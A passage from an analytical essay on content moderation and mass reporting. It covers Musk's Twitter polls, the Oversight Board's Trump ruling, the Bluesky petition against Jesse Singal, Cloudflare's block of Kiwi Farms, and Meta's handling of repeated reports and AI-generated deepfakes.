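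Fake accounts could well have decided the first poll, on Trump's return, but they probably did not decide the second, on the amnesty. Musk wrote, while voting was open, that "Bot & troll armies might be running out of steam soon". In the first poll, yes led by 3.6 percentage points, or about 540,000 votes. If bots cast 3.6 per cent of the votes, all for yes, then genuine voters were evenly split. The bots may equally have voted mostly no, in which case Trump's real majority was bigger. For the amnesty, fake accounts would have needed to cast about 45 per cent of all votes, all for yes, to produce a tie among genuine voters.

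Musk's control over the questions mattered more than either problem. Voters could not choose a fixed-term suspension for Trump, a return with conditions, or a wait for the promised council. Musk decided many other cases without a poll, restoring the accounts of the psychologist Jordan Peterson, the satirical site Babylon Bee, the rapper Kanye West and the influencer Andrew Tate. He refused to restore Alex Jones, who had spread lies about the murder of schoolchildren at Sandy Hook, and gave the death of his own first child as a reason. A year later he put Jones's return to a poll and reinstated him when the vote favored it. *Elon Musk promises to reinstate suspended accounts* (Banares, 2022) reports that Musk accused activist groups of breaking a deal they had made with him about the council.

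Later polls show how much their effect depended on Musk. In December 2022, after suspending several journalists, he asked users when to restore their accounts and gave four options. The largest group chose "now". He replied that there had been too many options and ran the poll again with two, and when "now" won a majority he restored the accounts. Days later he asked whether he should step down as head of Twitter and promised to abide by the result. About 57 per cent of 17.5 million votes were in favour. He then endorsed a suggestion that only paying subscribers should vote on policy, which would have narrowed the electorate that had just voted against him. He remained chief executive until June 2023, when he gave the job to Linda Yaccarino but kept ownership of the company.

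Musk eventually did what most voters asked in each of these polls, which Facebook did not do in 2012. But Facebook had published in advance the conditions under which a vote would bind it, so users could see when it was relying on those conditions and could criticise them. Musk could decide after seeing the votes whether a question had been badly worded or how soon to act on the result.

The amnesty poll is also harder to defend from the standpoint of individual rights. People voting on Trump knew whose account was at stake, but those who voted for the amnesty could not have known which accounts they were restoring, and Musk did not say whether he meant permanent bans, temporary ones or both. Some of the suspended users had presumably lost their accounts by mistake and had a claim to a review. Others had harassed people, and their targets had a claim to safety. The poll applied one decision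 to both groups of suspended users, and the targets could have defeated the amnesty only by finding a few million allies in a day.

### What researchers measured afterwards

By mid-December Twitter had reportedly restored more than 15,500 accounts. Media Matters, a left-leaning American media watchdog, examined 50 of the most-followed and classed 28 per cent as promoting right-wing content (Seavey, in *Elon Musk favors right-wing over left-wing content*). The group took this as evidence that Musk favoured the right. To show that, it would need to know the politics of the accounts that stayed suspended, since an even-handed policy would also restore more right-wing accounts if Twitter had suspended more of them.

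The best evidence on hate speech covers the whole platform. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) collected English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023, the month before Twitter became X. They searched for posts containing words from a list of slurs and other hateful terms, then used Google's Perspective classifier to filter out those unlikely to be abusive. They checked 100 of the posts that passed the filter and judged 91 to be clearly harmful. They also collected ordinary posts to check whether people were simply posting more of everything.

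The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50 per cent higher after Musk's purchase than before it, while ordinary posts rose by 8 per cent. Posts with transphobic slurs increased most, from an estimated 115 a week to 418. Racist posts rose by 42 per cent. Hateful posts also received more likes, though the paper reports a doubling in its abstract and a 70 per cent increase in its results. Either figure undercuts Musk's claim that fewer people were seeing such posts. The researchers had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes as a substitute.

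The result can't be attributed to the amnesty poll. Hickey and colleagues compared the months before and after the purchase on 27 October, and the amnesty began more than a month later. Hateful posts had started to rise shortly before the purchase, perhaps because some users expected looser rules. The company then cut the staff who enforced its rules and dissolved its safety advisory council, while other users left for rival sites. A large spike in April 2023 followed a row over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman, though the increase is still 44 per cent without the worst week. The researchers make no causal claim. Their earlier paper, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), found a steeper rise in the first weeks, before most of the amnesty could have taken effect.

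To isolate the effect of the amnesty, researchers would have to follow the restored accounts and compare them with similar accounts that stayed suspended. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) took tweets from September 2022 and checked in February 2023 which of them Twitter had removed. Restorations could have distorted the results by bringing deleted tweets back, but the conclusions held when the researchers allowed for that. Restored accounts therefore made little difference to that sample of old tweets. The study did not cover what their owners posted after they returned.

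Hickey and colleagues also looked for the bots that Musk had promised to defeat. They found no decrease in activity by accounts that appeared to be coordinating, and randomly sampled accounts looked slightly more automated after the purchase than before. Governing Twitter by open poll would have required solving the bot problem first.

### An unelected board

The polls were a poor measure of what users wanted, but the Oversight Board did not try to measure it. Meta funds the Board, users do not elect its members, and the treaty it applies was written for governments. The legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin describes such arrangements as expert governance. She worries that when human rights specialists set the rules for online speech, political choices on which reasonable people differ look like technical ones. Evelyn Douek, also a legal scholar, has argued that human rights law leaves so many questions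 open that a company can invoke it while doing largely what it wants.

The Trump case supports Douek's argument. Board members working from the same treaty disagreed about whether his older posts mattered and what he should have to do before returning. Meta then drew on their ruling both to impose special penalties on him and to lift them. But the test did rule out suspending someone for an undefined period under a penalty that appears in none of the company's rules. The decision records no dissent from that finding, and Facebook stopped applying such a penalty to Trump within a month.

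The Board answers that Facebook chose to be judged by the treaty. The company had endorsed the United Nations principles on business and human rights, which ask firms to avoid contributing to abuses. It announced its formal human rights policy only in March 2021, two months after the suspension, but it also told the Board that Article 19 had informed the original decision. The Oversight Board (2021) replied to people who worried about Facebook's power over speech that they should worry about Facebook "making decisions outside of its own rules". This is a good answer to anyone who would have left the matter to Zuckerberg but a weaker one to Dvoskin, because the rules are also Facebook's, and enforcing them consistently gives users no say in what they contain.

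Peterson argued for polling in a tweet to Musk about Trump: "let the people decide. Right out in the open." The count was open, but it gave critics only a percentage to dispute. Critics of the Board's ruling can point to the unanswered questions about Facebook's design or side with the Board minority, because the Board published both. A poll also could not determine whether Trump's posts were still likely to get somebody hurt. Human rights lawyers have no special expertise in predicting riots either, and Meta's protocol sends that question to outside experts.

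Trump also applied pressure through lawsuits. In July 2021, as a private citizen, he sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube over the suspensions, and a judge dismissed the Twitter case the following year. In 2025, after he had won back the presidency, Meta agreed to settle for $25 million, X for about $10 million and YouTube for $24.5 million. The companies' motives are a matter of inference, but a president can influence regulation, prosecutions and government contracts, so a company has reasons to satisfy him regardless of how many users agree. The Oversight Board had anticipated some of this in 2021, when it recommended that Facebook insulate the staff who judge politicians' posts from political and economic interference. It also asked whether officeholders or their aides had contacted the company about Trump's suspension, and its decision lists that question among those Facebook would not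 answer.

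## Campaigns to remove one user or one site: Bluesky and Cloudflare

In December 2024, tens of thousands of people urged the social network Bluesky to ban one journalist, but Bluesky let the journalist stay. Two years earlier, campaigners had pressed Cloudflare, a company that protects websites against cyberattacks, to drop a forum whose members harassed people. Cloudflare refused at first, then blocked the forum three days later.

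### The petition against Jesse Singal

Jesse Singal is an American writer and podcast host who has questioned whether medical treatment is appropriate for children who say they are transgender. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, lists him among people it accuses of spreading harmful misinformation. *Bluesky suffered a full-on meltdown after a divisive journalist joined*, by Huggins, reports Singal's reply that critics have misreported him and that he long ago corrected the mistake GLAAD cites. He joined Bluesky in early December 2024, when it had about 25 million users. Many had left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it, with trans users among the first to leave, and some feared that Singal's followers would follow him to Bluesky and harass them.

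Bluesky could ban Jesse Singal only for breaking its rules. TechCrunch's *Bluesky at a crossroads as users petition to ban Jesse Singal* (2024) lists two main accusations against him. One was that he had harassed people on the platform, and the other was that he had shared patients' private medical information without their consent, which he disputes. The Change.org petition, *Bluesky Must Enforce its Community Guidelines Equally*, focused on the second. Its signatories accused him of uploading an image on 8 December that contained information from a patient's medical records. They reported his reply that the information did not identify anyone and objected that no reputable news organisation had confirmed this, but they did not claim that anyone had recognised the patient.

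| | Number | Share of 25 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, 13 December 2024 | about 18,000 | 0.07% |
| Signatures, a few days later | nearly 25,000 | 0.10% |
| Signatures, June 2026 | 28,389 | 0.11% |
| Users blocking Singal, mid-December 2024 | nearly 75,000 | 0.30% |

People can sign a Change.org petition without having a Bluesky account, so the blocks are better evidence of what users thought. Singal became the most blocked person on the site. But at least two thirds of the 75,000 people who had blocked him by mid-December had not signed the petition, and some of them may have been satisfied once they no longer saw his posts. The 75,000 were equal to 5 per cent of the roughly 1.5 million people who posted on Bluesky each day that November.

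### What Bluesky did, and under which rule

Bluesky suspended Singal's account, reinstated it and then labelled it "intolerant", which lets users hide his posts or put a warning on them. The reason for the suspension is disputed. Singal said the company had suspended him twice after users reported him en masse. The petitioners also counted two suspensions, but thought he deserved both. Bluesky's safety team said, without naming him, that a new tool for catching impersonators had flagged some accounts, which the company took down and later restored. If Singal's was one of them, the tool flagged him by mistake and the campaign may have played no part. But if the reports caused the suspension, a mobilised group briefly silenced him without anyone establishing that he had broken the rules.

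Under Bluesky's guidelines at the time, users were not allowed to "steal or distribute others' private personal information without their permission". In its statement, the safety team added that it would act only when the information was "personally identifiable and verifiable in-app". The rule the petitioners quoted did not include that condition, and Bluesky admitted that its guidelines were unclear.

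The condition is reasonable, because journalists who write about medicine often need to describe cases without naming patients. But a moderator may see nothing identifying in a record that the patient's relatives would recognise at once. The right to privacy belonged to the patient, and 28,000 signatures were not evidence of whether anyone could identify the patient. Bluesky could also have taken a milder step than the petitioners demanded by removing the image, at least while it checked, and leaving the account alone.

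Singal's own safety was also at risk. He published screenshots of eight Bluesky users writing about his death, one of whom imagined somebody beating him with a hammer. He told Huggins that the number of credible threats far exceeded anything he had experienced online before, and that Bluesky was slow to respond. The company was overstretched. Platformer's *Inside Bluesky's big growth surge* describes a core staff of 20 and says the company increased its contract moderators from 25 to 100 that November. Singal's complaint is still serious, because a threat of violence is easier to judge than a dispute over an anonymised medical record.

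Fediverse Report, a newsletter on decentralised social networks, argued that Bluesky was losing goodwill by keeping Singal, because its promise of a safe place was one of its main attractions. Other critics complained that the company applied its rules unevenly. In *Delusions of a Protocol*, the blogger azhdarchid contrasted Singal's treatment with that of a comics writer whom Bluesky reportedly punished for replying "lol" to news of the shooting of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, though one such comparison can't establish a pattern. Bluesky may also have had political reasons to be cautious about removing Singal. Donald Trump had just chosen Brendan Carr to head the US communications regulator, and Carr had promised to pursue companies that he thought suppressed conservative views.

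### Letting each user filter

As an alternative to banning a person, Bluesky gives users several ways to avoid them. A block stops two users from interacting and removes their earlier exchanges. Users can also share lists of accounts, which others can mute or block all at once. Labels mark a post or account as, for example, rude or intolerant, and each user chooses whether to hide it, see a warning first or see it as normal. Bluesky applies its own labels, but users can also subscribe to outside labelling services, which ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains — and bots* describes as a way of outsourcing moderation.

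Aaron Rodericks, Bluesky's head of trust and safety, defended the approach in Prospect's *Bluesky* (2024), saying that people should be able to express themselves freely and others should be able to "freely not listen to you". This is a good answer to unwelcome opinions. Whichever group is larger, someone who finds Singal's views on transgender medicine offensive can stop seeing them, and his readers can keep reading them.

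Blocking does not help the patient. If the image did identify someone, 75,000 people blocking Singal would still leave it visible to everyone else, including the people most likely to recognise the patient. Blocking has the same limit against harassment. A trans user who blocks Singal will not see what he writes about her, but his followers will, and some may contact her from accounts she does not know. Singal could block the eight people in his screenshots, but if one of them was serious, blocking would mainly keep him from seeing the warning.

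People can also use the filters to harass. In its transparency report, Bluesky (2026) said that users filed 119,344 reports about lists in 2025 and that some users gave lists abusive names to attack the people on them. The company now hides such a list from everyone except its creator until the creator changes the wording. In a separate petition, *Urge Bluesky to eliminate all moderation (Block) lists*, petitioners asked the company to abolish shared lists. Transgender Map, a website hostile to Singal, describes a user-made label that marked accounts as "Jesse Singal follower". Such a label may warn people about likely harassers, but it also marks reporters who follow Singal for work.

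In October 2025 Bluesky began testing a system that puts toxic replies behind an extra click. The company says daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79 per cent, and takes this as a sign that users were seeing less abuse. They probably were, but people don't report replies they never see, so the figure is weak evidence of how much abuse people were still writing.

Bluesky's founders hoped that dissatisfied communities could eventually run their own services under their own rules. Sheffield (2025), in *User ban controversy reveals Bluesky's decentralized aspiration isn't reality*, argues that the technology is so complicated that even the largest alternative network has not become independent. If a network did become independent, its members could exclude Singal from it, but he could still write about them elsewhere.

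### Bluesky's rules since the petition

Singal still had his account in October 2025, when a user asked Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, whether the company had banned him yet. According to TechCrunch's *Waffles eat Bluesky*, she replied "WAFFLES!", an allusion to a joke about people who take offence at things nobody said. Many users were furious. In a more serious post, quoted on azhdarchid's blog, she wrote, "We built a decentralized network so you could run your own moderation".

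The company's written rules are less hands-off than that. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025), in force since 15 October 2025, encourage communities to build their own moderation tools but leave baseline rules and final decisions to the company. They now prohibit sharing medical data and don't specify that the data must identify someone. They also protect factual reporting on matters of public interest. If Singal posted the same image today, his critics could cite the rule on medical data, and he could cite the protection for reporting. The guidelines don't state which takes priority.

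Bluesky has been clearer about how it treats the number of reports. It says it ranks reports by severity and patterns of behaviour, and does not remove content because of volume alone. It distinguishes people who independently report something harmful from campaigns that target users for their opinions, and its guidelines prohibit mass reporting in bad faith. The Singal campaign fits neither description neatly. It was organised, and many signatories plainly objected to Singal's opinions, but the petition cited a specific rule and a specific post. A moderator could not tell from the organisers' motives whether the post broke that rule.

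Since November 2025, Bluesky has also given strikes for violations, with penalties that rise from warnings through suspensions to a permanent ban. Its transparency report is inconsistent about the most serious violations. Under one passage, the first offence leads to permanent removal, while under another, a user can commit up to four such violations before a permanent suspension. *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company introduced an inbox at the end of October 2026 where users can follow reports, strikes and appeals. The inbox doesn't show how many strikes lead to a permanent ban (Rijo, 2026, *Bluesky app gains a moderation inbox that shows strikes against accounts*), so users can't tell from it how close they are to losing their accounts.

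### Cloudflare refuses, then blocks Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is the largest and longest-running online harassment forum, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of attempts to shut it down. Its members harassed Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian trans activist who streamed on Twitch, and in August 2022 the harassment culminated in a swatting, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. The Associated Press (2022) reported that Sorrenti then started the campaign against Cloudflare.

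Cloudflare protected the forum Kiwi Farms against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a site with traffic until it stops working. It did not host the forum and could not delete posts from it. Dropping Kiwi Farms would have left the site online but exposed to these attacks.

On 31 August Cloudflare refused to drop Kiwi Farms, though it did not name the site. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, chief executive Matthew Prince and head of public policy Alissa Starzak compared ending protection for a repugnant site to a fire brigade ignoring a fire because the homeowner is a bad person. They conceded that dropping such sites would be "the popular choice", but said they would follow "legal process, not popular opinion".

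Cloudflare's best argument against dropping sites was what had happened after it dropped The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, in 2017 and 8chan, a conspiracy forum, in 2019. Each time, authoritarian governments sharply increased their demands that it stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting its own explanation back to it. Cloudflare was receiving thousands of demands to drop sites every day, and its services protected more than a fifth of the web, so routinely yielding to complaints could do a great deal of damage.

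The comparison with a fire brigade is less convincing, because putting out a fire at a bully's house does not help him bully anyone, whereas Cloudflare's protection helped keep open a site where people were organising harassment. Cloudflare's usual complaints process also suited this case poorly. It forwards complaints about sites it doesn't host to the hosting company and the site's owner. Complainants can remain anonymous, but people already targeted by forum members have reason to be wary of any process that notifies the forum.

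On 3 September Cloudflare blocked the site. In Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Prince wrote that targeted threats had escalated over the previous 48 hours until there was an "immediate threat to human life". The company had been alerting police in several jurisdictions for two weeks, and he thought they were moving too slowly. He called the decision dangerous, warned against treating it as a precedent, and admitted it might provoke the forum's users further.

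Columbia Journalism Review reports that Sorrenti and others hailed the block as a victory for trans rights. They could still criticise it as late, since the swatting had already happened when Cloudflare refused to act. Critics of the block could quote Cloudflare's own post of 31 August, in which the company said it lacked the political legitimacy to decide what stays online. Cloudflare's announcement of the block gave no end date or conditions for lifting it, a defect the Oversight Board had criticised in Facebook's suspension of Trump.

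Prince expected Kiwi Farms to find other providers, as The Daily Stormer and 8chan had done, and it came back online. The administrators of a standalone forum can keep a full copy of its content and restore it elsewhere, so one company's refusal may only interrupt the forum.

### Did the campaign or the threats change Cloudflare's mind?

Prince said that Cloudflare was not acting "directly because of the pressure campaign", but Domain Incite, a trade news site, thought the decision was probably linked to it. Both can be right. Prince told The Washington Post that Kiwi Farms had become more threatening as it felt more threatened (SiliconANGLE, 2022). On that account, the campaign angered the forum's users, some of them made threats, and the threats led Cloudflare to act.

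The timing partly supports the company's account. By 31 August the campaign had been running for about a week and a half, and Cloudflare still refused. The 48 hours Prince described began after that refusal. Tech Newsday's *Cloudflare Explains why it Blocked Access to Kiwi Farms* quotes Starzak as saying that complaints had been coming in, but direct threats and specific information about plans prompted the decision. But the refusal had also given campaigners a new grievance, so public pressure may have risen over the same days.

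Whether or not Cloudflare had yielded to pressure, it also had a reason to deny it, because an admission would have invited more campaigns, including from governments. Its later explanation doesn't quite match its first. In September, Prince called the danger unlike anything the company had seen from any customer, and said it should have waited for legal process in the earlier cases. In December, Starzak's *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* grouped all three sites as having inspired physical harm offline that neither the police nor other providers had effectively addressed. Much of that was already true of Kiwi Farms on 31 August.

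Internal records could largely settle the question by showing when staff first saw each threat, what they sent to the police, and whether they were discussing danger or lost customers when they changed their minds. The most useful comparison would be with equally specific threats on other sites that Cloudflare protected and nobody was campaigning against. If Cloudflare kept protecting those sites, public attention probably mattered. Starzak describes all three voluntary terminations as well publicised, which is some evidence that attention mattered, though cutting off a notorious site also creates publicity.

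Even if the campaign provoked the threats, that was no reason to ignore them. Sorrenti was entitled to object to being harassed, and the people who threatened violence were responsible for their threats. But a provider that blocks sites over threats needs to check who wrote them. Otherwise, someone who wanted a forum blocked could post a threat there himself.

### The two decisions compared

Neither company had a rule that clearly settled its case. The petitioners' reading of Bluesky's published text was plausible, but the company rejected it by adding a condition. Cloudflare's rules for sites it hosted prohibited revealing sensitive personal information and inciting violence, but Kiwi Farms used only its security services. For those services, Cloudflare said it would drop content that was illegal in the United States, such as child abuse material and sex trafficking. It could have argued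 that criminal threats also qualified. Instead it left its policy unchanged and called the block an emergency exception.

The danger at Kiwi Farms was more urgent, according to Cloudflare, and came from the forum's own users. On Bluesky, the clearest threats of violence were against Singal, the man the petitioners wanted removed. One user argued that a ban would be in Singal's interest, because otherwise someone he had upset might kill him. Banning him for that reason would have rewarded the people making the threats. The danger to the patient was a better reason to act, but it depended on whether the image identified anyone, and removing the image would have been a more precise remedy than banning Singal. Cloudflare had no equally narrow option, because it could only block the whole site or leave it alone.

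Cloudflare published no estimate of how many people had joined the campaign, and its stated reason for the block did not depend on that number. A single reliable report of a planned attack would have justified the block just as well. On Bluesky, a message from the patient saying that a neighbour had recognised the record would have been better evidence than another 10,000 signatures. Moderators can easily miss such reports among the many others they receive. In 2025 Bluesky's users filed 2.49 million reports of spam and 3,170 of doxxing (publishing someone's private details), though the company introduced the doxxing category only late in the year.

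## A cartoon reported 397 times: what mass reporting does

Hundreds of user reports can be as ineffective as one. In early December 2021, a Facebook page that called itself a Croatian news portal posted a two-minute cartoon in which a piper rids a town of rats. Users reported it 397 times, and Meta's reviewers found nothing wrong with it in about 40 decisions. The Oversight Board's June 2022 ruling, *Knin cartoon*, gives the best account of how that happened.

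The cartoon was Disney's "Pied Piper" with a new Croatian narration and the town renamed from Hamelin to Knin, which was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people still use tractors to taunt them. In the video, the piper comes from Čavoglave, a village known for a singer whose band recorded an anti-Serb war song. He herds the rats into a tractor, they disappear "forever from these lands", and everyone else lives happily ever after. Neither the narrator nor the caption mentions Serbs.

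The few Serbs still living around Knin had the most at stake, with a claim to equal treatment and to safety. Whoever ran the page could defend the video as free speech, and perhaps as satire, since it carried the name of a Croatian website whose jokes had already prompted a debate in parliament.

| | Number | Per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Views | more than 380,000 | |
| Reactions | more than 2,400 | 6.3 |
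| Comments | more than 1,200 | 3.2 |
| Shares | more than 540 | 1.4 |
| User reports | 397 | 1.0 |
| User reports for hate speech | 362 | 0.95 |

The cartoon received one report for every 960 views. That is a poor measure of how many people objected, because one person can account for several views and most people who dislike a post scroll past it. Some objected in the comments instead, where one person wrote "Hate is a disease." But the cartoon drew more shares than reports, so it would have stayed up if Meta had simply compared the two. Most of the people who reacted, commented or shared were in Croatia.

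### Forty reviews with the same answer

Croatian-speaking reviewers assessed the early reports and decided that the video broke no rule. After they had reached that decision a certain number of times within a set period, an automatic system began rejecting further reports without human review. Most of the about 40 human decisions came when users appealed, so the 397 reports directly led to fewer than 20 reviews. A user whose report the system rejected, apparently living in Serbia, took the case to the Oversight Board.

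Meta stood by its decision to leave the cartoon up when the Board shortlisted the case. In late January 2022, after the Board had chosen the case for full review, Meta's policy staff decided that the cartoon broke the spirit of the hate speech rule, though not its letter, and removed it. Later, while writing up their reasons for the Board, they decided that it broke the letter as well and that every earlier review had been wrong. Both decisions depended on whether the rule covered attacks that don't name their target. In January Meta still assumed that the wording didn't cover them, so it relied on the rule's purpose, but it later concluded that the wording did. One user's appeal to the Board led Meta to remove a video that it had left up despite 397 reports.

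The Board agreed that the cartoon was hate speech. Meta's internal guidance already prohibited comparing people to vermin, and the place names, the song and the tractor left little doubt about whom the rats represented. The video also celebrated the expulsion of an ethnic group, which the same rule prohibited. The Board also found a veiled threat. Meta had argued that expulsion without violence is not a violent threat, but the Board replied that forcing people out is itself an act of violence, and that the tractor alluded to a real case of it. The Board didn't expect the post to cause imminent harm, but thought a company may remove speech on weaker grounds than a government needs to punish it.

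The ruling is least convincing on the clarity of the rule. The Board held that the rule covered implicit attacks but was not worded clearly enough, and cited the mistaken reviews as evidence. If trained reviewers could not tell that the rule applied, a user could hardly have been sure either. That would be a good reason not to punish the account, but a weaker reason to leave the cartoon up.

Forty people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If each reviewer judged independently and had even a one-in-ten chance of spotting the violation, the probability that all 40 would miss it is about 1.5 per cent. The reviewers presumably shared a reason for clearing the cartoon, and the Board thought it was their instructions. Meta tells ordinary reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to consider intent, which makes their decisions more consistent but not always correct.

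Escalation is supposed to catch such cases, but no reviewer sent the video to a specialist team, a failure the Board called "a systemic breakdown". Meta encouraged reviewers to escalate when in doubt and when content was "trending", but gave them no clear threshold for what counted as trending. The automatic system may have made this worse, since reviewers who never see the later reports are less likely to notice that a post is trending.

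The Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell users and reviewers plainly that the rule covers implicit references. Meta agreed only in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, saying it would remove implicit hate speech if someone escalated it and the intent was reasonably clear. Its example was a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally with the caption "wow", which could express admiration or horror. The caution is sensible for that photograph, but a reviewer who recognised the Serbs in the cartoon would still have to escalate it, and in this case no reviewer did.

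Meta told the people who had reported the cartoon that it broke no rules, but did not tell them when it later reversed that decision. It blamed "technical and resource limitations". In its later response to the Board, Meta said it already informed everyone when it changed a decision on content they had reported. The two statements conflict unless Meta had fixed the problem in the meantime.

### Why Meta merges and closes reports

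Meta combines reports of the same post, a practice it calls deduplication. Meta says it does this to "ensure consistency in reviewer decisions and enforcement actions", as quoted in the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*. Deduplication also saves reviewers from looking at the same post hundreds of times.

Merging reports also protects speakers from organised groups that report lawful posts to silence the people who wrote them. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members reported activists and other critics of the government for invented violations. They had filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. Those figures are for complaints rather than removals, but the tactic makes sense if every new report triggers another review.

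Suppose each reviewer has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly removing a permitted post. After 40 independent reviews, the chance that at least one reviewer has removed it is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. People who keep reporting the post can therefore get it removed even if most reviewers would leave it up.

Even a few reports can have this effect without any sign of a campaign. A transgender and non-binary couple posted pictures of themselves on Instagram, bare-chested with their nipples covered, to raise money for surgery. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Gender identity and nudity* (2024), three users reported one post for pornography and self-harm, and reviewers found no violation. A fourth report sent the post to another reviewer, who removed it as sexual solicitation. Meta removed a second post by the couple after its automated systems flagged it for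 the third time. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board looks into anti-trans posts that the company won't remove* reports that Meta restored both posts when the couple appealed to the Board, which agreed that neither should have been removed.

The first of these posts would have stayed up if Meta had stopped reviewing it after three reports. The Knin cartoon, which was hate speech, did stay up after Meta stopped reviewing reports about it. Closing later reports keeps the early reviewers' decision in place, which protects lawful speakers if that decision was right but leaves targets exposed if it was wrong. More reviews of the same kind would not have helped the Serbs of Knin, because every reviewer was following the same instructions.

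A better approach would be to use the number of reports to decide who reviews a post. After, say, a hundred reports, the system could send the post to a specialist who knows the country and may consider intent, and close later reports only after that review. An organised group could still force a specialist to review any post it disliked, but it would get only one careful decision. Specialists would also have less time for posts that few people report. The Board did not propose such a rule, but it asked Meta to study whether reviewers needed more ways to escalate posts and whether automatically closing reports was keeping viral posts from specialists.

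### Which report should stand for the rest?

When Meta merges reports, one of them represents all the others, and which one the system picks can decide the case. Under some of its harassment rules, Meta removes a post about a private adult only if the target reports it herself. A video mocking a woman might draw 200 reports, including her own. If the system passes a stranger's report to the reviewer, the reviewer will find no violation, even though the woman reported the video as the rule requires.

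In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (April 2025), the Oversight Board recommended that Meta choose the report most likely to have come from the target. The Board would count the recommendation as implemented when Meta supplied data showing that decisions on such reports had improved. It also asked Meta to ensure that any technical solution considered possible harm to groups already at risk.

Meta promised only to assess whether this was feasible. Its response, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025), said the system already reduced the risk. When people report a post at different times, several human reviewers look at it before the system starts closing reports automatically, and reviewers check frequently reported posts again at set intervals. This makes a reviewer more likely to see the target's own report, but the odds are still poor. If reviewers see five of 200 reports,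 chosen at random, the chance that hers is included is 2.5 per cent. She may also report late, because targets often learn of a post from somebody else. Picking out her report would be much more reliable than leaving it to chance.

### When hardly anyone complains

Far fewer people reported the Polish post than the cartoon. In April 2023 a Facebook user whose profile said "I am a transphobe" posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that "hang themselves" and the words "spring cleaning". It drew fewer than 50 reactions, most of them supportive. Over the following weeks, 11 users reported it a total of 12 times.

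Meta's system closed ten of the reports without human review, partly because it had scored the post as low in severity and unlikely to spread. The other two reached reviewers under the rule on suicide, and both reviewers found no violation. No human looked at any of the reports for hate speech. Three users appealed, and a reviewer considered one appeal and rejected it. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta removed the post under its rules on suicide and hate speech and disabled the account, which had enough earlier violations to justify that.

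Meta told the Board that its reviewers had applied the internal guidance correctly. Under that guidance, a flag without a human figure apparently did not count as depicting a group of people, so a joke about the flag hanging itself was not treated as a joke about people. In its 2024 decision, the Board recommended changing this guidance. It also thought the system could have considered the user's profile when scoring severity. That would have helped with this post, since Meta's rules already prohibited declaring oneself intolerant of a protected group.

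It is reasonable to consider low reach, because a post that few people see usually does less harm, but doing so works against small groups. A post that circulates mainly among people who enjoy it will attract few complaints, and the system then treats it as unimportant. EFF, an American digital rights group, told the Board that Facebook commonly failed to send posts for human review, and that the problem grew worse when Meta cut the number of moderators during the pandemic.

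The problem is worse when the target is one person. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress with her underwear showing. Meta's system flagged it the next day, but no human looked at it. Two users then reported it for pornography and one of them appealed, but still no human reviewed it. The user who appealed told the Oversight Board that the woman was a friend who had not consented and had already closed her account.

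Meta's specialists finally examined the video because the Board asked about it. They left it up for adults, according to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, and explained that they had no indication of "a real person" because the woman had not reported it. If she had, they said, the video would have broken the rule on sharing intimate images without consent. More reports from strangers would apparently have made no difference. The report had to come from the woman, who no longer had an account and might never have seen the video.

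Meta ignored the friend because it can't easily verify that someone speaks for the person in a video, and false claims could lead it to remove images that consenting adults had chosen to share. The Board proposed letting users name trusted friends or relatives in advance who could report on their behalf. This guards well against impostors, but it would not have helped this woman unless she had named someone before closing her account. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider reports from anyone who recognised a person without an account, which would have covered her but would be easier to abuse.

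The Board ordered the video's removal on 23 June 2026 (MLex, *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says*, 2026), about nine months after it appeared. The Board also held that sexualised AI impersonation is non-consensual by default, so evidence that a video impersonates a real person should count as a sign that she did not agree to it. It wanted the reporting form to have a separate category for such videos. The friend could have explained who the woman was, but the complaint reached Meta as one about pornography.

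Two more decisions followed on 17 September 2026. One concerned the young Muslim woman in the manipulated video that the Board had ordered removed from Facebook. She had spoken in a television interview as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. In the altered video, described in Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), she introduces herself as a newly appointed health official and gives advice about diet while eating junk food. Meta found no violation because its rule on unwanted manipulated images did not cover invented actions. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, the system had automatically closed both the user's report and the appeal. The Oversight Board noted that the video belonged to a viral series of similar posts on several platforms. Someone judging a report of one copy would therefore have seen only a fraction of the abuse.

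The other decision concerned a Labour councillor in Scotland. A Facebook album from November 2025 included a video, apparently made with AI, in which she seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. In Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the company said it left the video up because its protection against unwanted manipulated images did not cover adult public figures, the remark did not describe all refugees as criminals, and the video seemed intended as comedy. According to Infostart, Meta also pointed out that none of its trusted partners had flagged the video. Those partners are NGOs and researchers, few of whom are likely to monitor posts about a local councillor.

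The Board found that the video broke the rule on hateful conduct and should have carried a clear AI label. The councillor said the fake had caused her serious personal strain, and ten months had passed before the ruling. The Board recommended, among other things, using signs of AI manipulation to decide which reports humans should see first. This could help people with few supporters, because a system can look for such signs without waiting for many people to complain. The system would need to combine these signs with other evidence of harm, or harmless AI jokes would fill the queue.

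### What the number of reports can tell an automated system

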